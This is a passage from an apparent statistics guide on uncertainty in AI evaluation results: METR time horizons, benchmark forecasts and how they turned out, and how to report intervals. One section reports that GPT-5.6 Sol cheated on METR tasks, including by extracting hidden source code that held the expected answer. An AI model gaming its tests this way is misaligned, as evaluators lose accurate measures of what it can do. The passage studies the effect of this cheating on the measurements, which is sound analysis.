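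Unlike the intervals in the previous section that reflect only repeated attempts, this procedure estimates how much the horizon would have changed if METR had built another task suite of the same size in the same way. But it keeps each task's recorded human time and uses the same type of curve, scoring rules and harness for every sample.

The choice of harness can affect a model's measured horizon. When METR replaced its own harness with a widely used alternative, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of this was chance variation between attempts, though GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly better with the old harness. On the newer suite, each of the three models METR compared had almost the same horizon with both harnesses.

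The choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon on the newer suite is 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. The newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one, and the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model's curve is nearly flat at the top of the range. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The predicted success rate falls only from 50% at 12 hours to 37% at 30 hours, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

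If the model either always passes or always fails each of the 31 long tasks, the random selection of tasks gives its average success rate a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points. The curve is so flat that raising the success rate at 12 hours from 50% to 59% multiplies the horizon by about 1.8.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

In March 2026, METR examined how much other choices in the analysis affect its results. The table summarises the effects on the 50% horizon.

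| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Does the bootstrap redraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Type of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Use of public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them; usually within 5–10% for other models | Yes, unless a model trained on them |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | The scatter, but not the bias |
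| Regularization mistake, since corrected | Up to 20% lower for recent models | No |

The type of curve matters because the standard one predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. AI systems occasionally fail these tasks, and a few failures make the fitted curve flatter, which raises the 50% horizon of a strong model. To demonstrate this, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

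METR tried other reasonable curves, whose estimates of Opus 4.6's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. It also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A version of the standard curve with the same β for every model predicted best. By METR's figures, that version would give Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours.

Thirty-four of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Without these tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. If so, the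 drop is sampling noise, which the interval already includes.

Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. This bias is present in every bootstrap sample, because resampling the tasks doesn't change their recorded times.

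To estimate the bias, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%. A simpler test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

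A mistaken regularization penalty on steep curves made every fitted curve slightly too flat until METR removed it in March 2026. The old bootstrap intervals did not reveal the error because METR had fitted every bootstrap sample with the same penalty.

METR notes that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the published intervals. This is limited reassurance, because those intervals account only for uncertainty from the selection of tasks. Suppose an interval extends a factor of 2 either side of the estimate, the error in the logarithm of the horizon is normal, and the true horizon is typically 36% below the estimate, as the noise correction suggests for Opus 4.6. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true horizon about 76% of the time.

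Some corrections would raise the estimates. METR leaves out people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failures into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. One of the method's main authors calculates in a post for METR that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average human time by about 25%.

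### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A single scoring rule can matter more than all of these choices. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

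| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The interval for the usual rule contains neither of the other two estimates. Resampling would not reveal this discrepancy, because the analyst applies the same rule to every bootstrap sample. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives an especially wide interval because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

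Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task in the intended way, while counting it as success measures how often the model can obtain a passing mark. The first rule gives no credit for a task that the model cheated on but could have solved honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

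### Why growth can be better known than level

All the models attempt the same tasks, and METR compares them with the same human times, so their horizons share many errors. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, by the formula for the curve. The ratio between any two horizons would still be correct, and so would the time that horizons take to double.

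In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's own intervals are also proportionally narrower for the doubling time than for horizons. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. That is roughly 20% either way, compared with a factor of 2 for a typical horizon.

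Errors in individual horizons also have less effect on the estimated growth rate because the horizons span a wide range. On the newer suite, the first version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, a difference of 6.5 doublings. If the later figure were twice as high as it should be relative to the earlier one, the true difference would be 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 18% longer.

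Rankings benefit too, as in the paired comparisons of the previous section. Suppose two models' horizons each have an interval that extends a factor of 2 either way. The interval for the ratio of the two horizons would extend a factor of 2.7 either way if their errors were independent, but only 1.55 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale.

The published intervals cannot show this, because METR runs a separate bootstrap for each model. A paired bootstrap would use the same redrawn tasks for both models in each sample and calculate the ratio of their horizons. Even then, small differences would mean little. In its post on the method's limitations, METR advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

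### When the errors do not cancel

The same error can affect models very differently near the end of the task range. Removing the public tasks made a large difference only to Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that analysis. Noise in human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A comparison of two models in that range depends mostly on how far each model's curve extends beyond the data.

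Cheating does not cancel either, because some models cheat much more than others.

An error that grows with capability can make progress look faster than it is. The regularization mistake did this by raising the horizons of strong models and tending to lower those of weak ones. Errors in the lengths of long tasks could also exaggerate growth. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, they mainly raise the horizons of the strongest models.

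METR's post argues that such errors would hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. For example, if METR overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of 2.5 relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, the doubling time would be wrong by only about 10%. The same error matters more over a shorter period, and the post acknowledges that a systematic error in the estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

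ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR's more skilled participants tended to attempt the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. This cannot be tested with the available data.

The change of task suite in January 2026 shows that task selection can also affect the trend. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new figure since 2023 was just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allowed for an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite kept 155 of the original 170, some of them revised. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution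 of difficulty.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven scale for its difficulty to AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about an hour, so trends that begin in 2023 or 2024 include this easy stretch and may overstate how quickly the same improvement in ability would lengthen horizons today.

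### What the critics say

Critics say that the suite has too few long tasks, and METR agrees. It says that long tasks are expensive to build and time, and that it preferred quality to quantity. Critics also say that the model treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult. METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty, but thinks that modelling the difference is relatively unlikely to move horizons outside their intervals.

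Other critics doubt that the tasks, however many there are, represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Every task is marked automatically, none requires dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

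METR had described these features of the tasks in its original paper and found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. According to the paper, the participants were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they knew much less about each task's background than someone doing similar work in their own job. A 2-hour task in the suite is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

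METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Not every set of tasks has a meaningful horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although longer jobs should generally pay more.

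Recent data from AI companies suggest that the gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for real tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Much of this gap may come from differences in the people used for comparison, since an expert may do a task up to ten times as fast as METR's participants. The extrapolation also uses another capability index to predict horizons that METR had not measured, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

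A constant gap, even a 33-fold one, would not affect the growth rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If so, the growth rate on the benchmark does not apply to this kind of work either. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether the gap is widening, particularly since OpenAI changed its method during 2026.

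### The November 2026 update

METR extended its measurements on 20 November 2026 with new evaluations of public models on work related to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

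Longer tasks should make the upper limits of the intervals more informative if the human times are reliable. Open-ended tasks address part of Witkin's criticism, but people have to judge the results, which brings back the grader error described in the previous section. The earlier change of suite moved old and new models' horizons in opposite directions, so a difference between a horizon measured on the new tasks and one measured on the old suite could come from the tasks rather than the models.

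## Forecasts of AI evaluation results and how they turned out

A forecast of next year's best benchmark score can be wrong even if today's scores contain no error, because next year's score depends on which models companies release, how hard they work on that benchmark and whether they publish the results. Forecasters also start from the same published scores, so their errors are likely to be similar.

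### Five benchmarks and 421 forecasters

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025 on AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later compared the answers with the outcomes. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the panel was unusually optimistic about the pace of AI progress.

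Respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, appeared in an earlier section. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and about four in ten did.

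| Benchmark | Respondents | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 | 87% |
| Cybench | 345 | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 | 77% |

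These forecasts were good for a year in which some scores more than doubled, but they were far less precise than one would expect from the number of respondents. The standard error of a median is about 1.25*s*/√*n* when the individual forecasts are roughly normal. If the 345 forecasts for Cybench had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be about 1 point, and a 95% interval would run from 60% to 64%. The outcome was 18 points above the top of that interval. Even if the standard deviation were 30 points, the median would have missed by about ten standard errors.

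The same calculation would give intervals of about 2 points either side of the median for all four benchmarks scored in percentages, and only the FrontierMath interval would contain the outcome. The root mean square error of the four medians was 12 points.

The respondents' own intervals did much better. Even on Cybench, 70% of them contained the outcome, because respondents were expressing doubt about the future, which the standard error leaves out. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended 80%. But all the intervals for a question are tested against a single outcome. If the best Cybench score had been 95%, many more of that question's 130 intervals would have missed it.

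### What the Cybench forecasters shared

Everyone who answered the Cybench question read that the best score so far was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model, but Binksmith and colleagues did not know this when they wrote the survey. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points over the stated score. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated figure may explain about half of the miss.

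Epoch AI identified two other likely causes from a few dozen respondents' explanations. Some respondents thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would invite scrutiny.

Metaculus also hosted the survey's questions, and in early 2025 its forecast for Cybench, based on only three people, was 62.3%. This was close to the median of the survey's 345 forecasters. The match is partly luck, but it shows how little the larger number of forecasters helped on this question.

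An outdated baseline also affected a question about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Applying the forecast growth rate to the later starting figure would have given about $22 billion, closing around 40% of the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

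### An accurate median from two inaccurate groups

The accuracy of the FrontierMath median, which looks like the survey's best forecast, depended on when the survey was open. On 20 December 2024, about halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark, where the previous best had been 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median answer before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median answer after it was about 10 points too high. The median of all answers was within 1 point of the outcome.

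AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 138 forecasters before the o3 announcement and 275 after it, across the whole survey. The median would have been badly wrong if the survey had closed a day before the announcement, despite more than a hundred respondents, and too high if it had opened a day after. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for either group would have been less than 2 points.

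Part of the later overestimate may come from a change of measurement. The 25% score for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, but the survey resolved the question using Epoch AI's results, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Forecasters who started from 25% therefore started about 6 points too high. Corrections to a benchmark can also cause forecast errors. Epoch AI's later corrections to FrontierMath raised scores, so forecasts based on the old version would be too low for the new one even if the models improved exactly as expected.

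The accuracy of the other near-perfect median, for RE-Bench, is also uncertain, because the outcome of 1.13 came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. For OSWorld, Epoch AI revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the reported coverage may still reflect the lower figure. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a test that was not yet final.

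### Extrapolating from release dates

A statistical method avoids guesses about companies' motives, but it has shared errors of its own. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast three of the same benchmarks with two equations:

Elo rating = c × release date + d

Benchmark score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(e × Elo rating + f))]

The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, the website where people compare models' answers. The first equation predicts the rating of future leading models with a straight line through the best-rated models at each date. The second is an S-shaped curve that converts the rating into a benchmark score. For RE-Bench, the curve levels off at 1.67, the estimated maximum achievable score, instead of 1.

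Pimpale and colleagues chose this approach after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points for the method based on Elo and 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method based on a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks did slightly better than Elo, with an error of 8.2 points, but those scores were not available for every leading model.

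The forecasts for January 2026 came in two versions. The lower one, 54%, assumed weak elicitation, meaning that developers put little effort into the prompts, tools and surrounding program that help a model perform well. The higher one, 87%, assumed strong elicitation and used the best published results. Elicitation can change scores substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple program and 62% with the best public one.

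| Forecast for the end of 2025 or January 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 88% | 62% | 60% |
| Metaculus (three or four forecasters) | 77.3% | 62.3% | 52.3% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, strong elicitation | 87% | 66% | – |
| Pimpale and colleagues, weak elicitation | 54% | 55% | – |
| Outcome (best published score) | 80.9% | 82% | 72.6% |

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points below the strong-elicitation forecast. That score can't show whether the 54% forecast was right, because that forecast was for a much simpler program. On Cybench, the strong-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. The survey, Metaculus and the extrapolation were within 4 points of one another on Cybench, and all missed by 16 to 20 points.

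The human and statistical forecasts had some causes of error in common. Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had made far less effort to get good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified. If developers later try harder, forecasts extrapolated from the earlier scores will be too low, whether made by a person or with an equation. Pimpale and colleagues' table of results also lacks a Cybench score for o1, whose 45% the survey had missed.

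On SWE-bench Verified, the extrapolation and the survey were both too high, as was *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the scenario's forecast of 85% by mid-2025 with a best actual score of 74.5%. The scenario and some of the survey's respondents started from a score of 72%, roughly o3's announced result. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that result because it allowed five attempts per task. The extrapolation used a curve with an upper limit of 100%, which the faulty tasks described earlier probably made unreachable.

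### What the bootstrap left out

Pimpale and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 samples to estimate when scores would reach certain levels. For a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation, their best guess was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, their best guess was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best RE-Bench score had passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year before their best guess but probably within the interval.

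The bootstrap redraws the models and refits the equations, so the interval includes the uncertainty from having data on only a few leading models. Every refit uses the same straight-line and S-shaped forms and the same assumed maximum score, and assumes that the relationship between ratings and benchmark scores will continue. The researchers warned that reasoning models such as o1, which spend more computation on each answer, might break this relationship and make their forecasts too low. The bootstrap cannot show how large this effect will be, because most of the models it redraws predate the change.

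The backtest includes some of this error, because it compares predictions with scores from models released later. Its typical error of 9.5 points is comparable to the misses of 6 and 16 points on the two percentage benchmarks. But some of the backtest's periods were only two months long, while the real forecasts looked almost a year ahead. The researchers say they have little evidence about the method's accuracy over longer periods.

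### Prediction intervals from hidden abilities

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, developed a method that gives a prediction interval for each score. It assumes that a few hidden abilities determine how well a model does on every benchmark. For each model,

θ = α + βx

where θ is the model's set of abilities, α is the part that it shares with other models in its family, such as Llama 3, and x describes the model's size and the amount of its training data. The expected score on a benchmark is then

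γ + (1 − γ) / [1 + exp(−(λθ + b))]

Here γ is the score from pure guessing, λ measures how much the benchmark depends on each ability, and b measures how easy the benchmark is. Actual scores scatter around this expected value.

The method simulates many scores for an untested model and takes the middle 95% as the interval. For each simulated score, it draws plausible values of the parameters and of the family's abilities, calculates the expected score, and draws a score from the scatter around it. Most of the interval's width comes from the scatter and little from uncertainty about the parameters, so an interval that included only uncertainty about the fitted curve would be much too narrow for predicting one model's score.

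Cai and colleagues fitted the model to 285 language models and 12 benchmarks, then tested it on about ten held-out models. They report that nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed scores, but give no percentage. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than forecasting. The data used for fitting included smaller versions of the same models, which provided a good deal of information about each family. The method also required each model's size and training data in advance, which developers of leading models often keep secret.

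The researchers also simulated data from their own equations and checked how often the parameters' intervals contained the true values. Coverage was close to 95% for most parameters, but for one benchmark's value of b, it fell from 90% with 100 model families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. We would expect this pattern if the fitting procedure left a small bias that did not shrink as the interval narrowed. The effect on predicted scores may be small, since uncertainty in the parameters contributes little to the width of the intervals for those scores.

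### Underestimates from 2022

All the benchmark forecasts in an earlier set missed in the same direction. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

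The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored well above the forecasts on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, despite their skill at forecasting world events.

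Treating these underestimates as a constant bias and raising all later forecasts would have had mixed results in the 2025 survey. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but would have made the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified worse. Adding 10 points to every median would also have turned an almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath into a clear overestimate. The two panels were very different, so a correction estimated from superforecasters in 2022 might not suit AI enthusiasts in 2025. The three underestimates are weak evidence of a lasting bias, because the forecasts all date from the months before ChatGPT's launch and could all have missed the same unexpected development.

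### Why benchmark forecasts miss together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores correlate strongly with those on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes an index built on this idea, which combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one number per model and predicts individual benchmark scores well. Ruan and colleagues, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, found that a single component explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

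If general capability grows faster than forecasters expect, many of their forecasts will be too low at once. The size of each miss also depends on where the score lies on its S-shaped curve. Suppose progress is half a unit greater than expected on the log-odds scale. Scores forecast at 50%, 60% and 88% would then turn out to be 62%, 71% and 92%, so the forecasts would miss by 12, 11 and 4 points.

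The announcement of o3 was a surprise of this kind, raising the best reported score from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to about 25% on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues found that later forecasts were generally higher on the other questions too. The announcement also affected the ranking of forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 8th among the 138 people who answered before it but 41st overall. Of the 275 later respondents, 33 (12%) finished ahead of him, compared with 5% of the other early respondents. Some of the later respondents' advantage came from knowing about o3.

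However, forecast errors can differ across benchmarks even when performance on them reflects a shared capability. The 80% figure describes differences among models. Forecasters can foresee many of these differences, such as the advantage of a large model over a small one, and their errors come from the part they did not foresee. Cai and colleagues also needed four hidden abilities to describe their 12 benchmarks well. In the 2025 survey, forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores but underestimated Cybench and OSWorld scores.

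*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large benchmark-specific errors can be. In the study, models predicted the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from written descriptions of tests. The capabilities of those two models were already fixed, so faster-than-expected progress could not explain the errors. GPT-5's predictions were still off by about 15 points on average, and in a small trial with seven doctoral students the average error was 19.6 points. People who know a benchmark's past scores should do better, but they will still make some errors unrelated to general progress.

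The effective-number formula from earlier applies to questions as well as to forecasters. If the forecast errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.2, the benchmarks are equivalent to 2.8 independent tests. At a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.7, and at 0.8 only 1.2. One year of results is not enough to determine the correlation, because it provides only one observation of how far general capability departed from expectations.

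Correlated errors across questions make it easy to mistake a lucky outlook for skill. Suppose the crowd's forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, and someone forecasts slightly more progress than the crowd on every question. If the crowd's errors on five questions are independent, this person has a 19% chance of beating the crowd on at least four. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between questions, the chance is 33%. The strategy would have worked in 2025, when the outcome was above the survey's median on four of the five benchmarks.

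Shared outcomes also weaken comparisons between groups of forecasters. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no significant difference in the scores for their benchmark forecasts (p = 0.39). The test treats respondents as independent, but they all forecast the same five outcomes. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 generally forecast faster progress, so one more release like o3 that year could have put most of them ahead.

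AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026. The new survey will add a second year of outcomes, and so only one more observation of the surprise that forecasters share, regardless of how many people took part.

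## How to report an interval that includes both kinds of error

Pollsters often acknowledge that their margin of error doesn't cover every source of error. AP-NORC's *January 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a sampling margin of 3.9 points for an American opinion survey with a 7.1% response rate, and adds that there may be other unmeasured error. Readers can't tell whether that error is likely to be a tenth of a point or ten points. An unmeasured error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as the survey's sampling standard error, would raise the margin to 5.5 points.

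An interval based only on sampling noise leaves out the error that forecasters share, which is usually the larger part in forecasts of AI evaluations. The median forecasts in the 2025 survey had standard errors of about 1 point but typically missed by 12 points. A useful interval therefore needs an estimate of the shared error, and the best source for it is a record of how far similar forecasts have missed.

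### Defining the quantity

A forecast that AI will score 70% on a benchmark next year could refer to the best score that any company publishes, or to one model's score in a test by the benchmark's maintainers. A precise forecast names the version of the benchmark, the tester, the tools the model may use and the date.

A reported interval must also specify which questions it covers. NIST's 2026 report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An interval for generalized accuracy has to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

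Suppose a benchmark's maintainers publish 500 new questions every year. An analyst extrapolates from past scores to forecast that when the maintainers test models in December 2027, the best one will answer 70% of that year's questions correctly.

The analyst then states that the interval accounts for variation in the choice of questions, the model's answers and the pace of AI progress, with the grader, prompt and tools held fixed. Messing recommends reporting the effect of changing such fixed choices as a sensitivity check beside the main estimate. For example, the analyst might note that a second grader scored last year's answers 3 points lower.

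### Adding past misses to sampling error

With 500 questions and a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. This includes variation from the choice of questions and from the randomness in a single answer to each.

The analyst estimates the rest by applying the same method to earlier years, using only the data available at the time. Suppose eight forecasts, each a year ahead, missed by +6, −14, +9, −3, −12, +8, +15 and −9 points. The misses average zero, so there is no constant bias to subtract. Their mean square is 104.5, and the root mean square is 10.2.

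The past scores also had sampling error. If they too came from 500 questions, about 4.2 of the 104.5 is sampling variance. The remaining 100.3 is the variance of the extrapolation error, which has a standard deviation of 10.0 points. Anyone who extrapolated the same trend would share this error.

The total for the new forecast is

√(2.05² + 10.0²) = 10.2 points

The combined error equals the root mean square of the raw misses, because the old and new tests have the same number of questions. Separating systematic error from sampling noise matters when the number of questions changes.

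| Questions | Sampling error | Extrapolation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Doubling the number of questions reduces the total by only 0.1 points. A forecasting method that halved the extrapolation error would reduce the total to 5.4.

Adding variances assumes that the two errors are uncorrelated. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard deviations would add instead, giving about 12 points, so the assumption matters little here.

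The backtests should cover the same time horizon as the forecast. If only shorter backtests are available, the analyst has to scale up their errors. If surprises accumulate like a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so an error of 5 points at three months becomes 10 points at a year. This conversion is rough, since one major release can change scores more in a week than they changed in the previous six months.

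### When there are few past misses

Eight misses give an imprecise estimate of the typical error, so a 95% interval should extend more than 1.96 standard deviations on each side. The usual remedy is the *t* distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when the estimate comes from few observations. The table shows the multiplier for different numbers of past misses, all with a root mean square of 10.2 points and no correction for bias.

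| Independent past misses | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Half-width of the interval, in points | Coverage if the analyst used 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.18 | 32 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 26 | 89% |
| 8 | 2.31 | 24 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 21 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 20 | 95% |

The effective sample size is the number of separate episodes, so eight benchmarks forecast in the same year may count as little more than one. Using the *t* distribution also means assuming that the errors are normal and that the future resembles the past, so the interval does not allow for a kind of shock that never occurred in the backtests.

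Forecasts near 0 or 100% need another adjustment. The interval for the 70% forecast runs from 46% to 94%, or 24 points either side. The same width around a 90% forecast would run from 66% to 114%. The analyst can avoid this by measuring errors in log-odds. At 70%, an error of 10.2 points is about 0.49 in log-odds, which gives an interval from 43% to 88%. The same log-odds error at 90% gives an interval from 75% to 97%.

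### What to publish

The analyst could publish the forecast like this:

> The forecast for the best score on 500 new questions in December 2027 is 70%. The 80% interval runs from 56% to 84%, and the 95% interval from 46% to 94%. Most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating AI progress a year ahead, and a longer test would not reduce it. The intervals assume the maintainers keep their current grader, prompt and tools.

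A small table would show where the width comes from.

| Source of error | Evidence | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 500 questions, one answer to each | 2.0 |
| Extrapolation | Eight earlier one-year forecasts | 10.0 |
| Total | | 10.2 |
| Grader, prompt and tools | A second grader gave scores 3 points lower | Not included |

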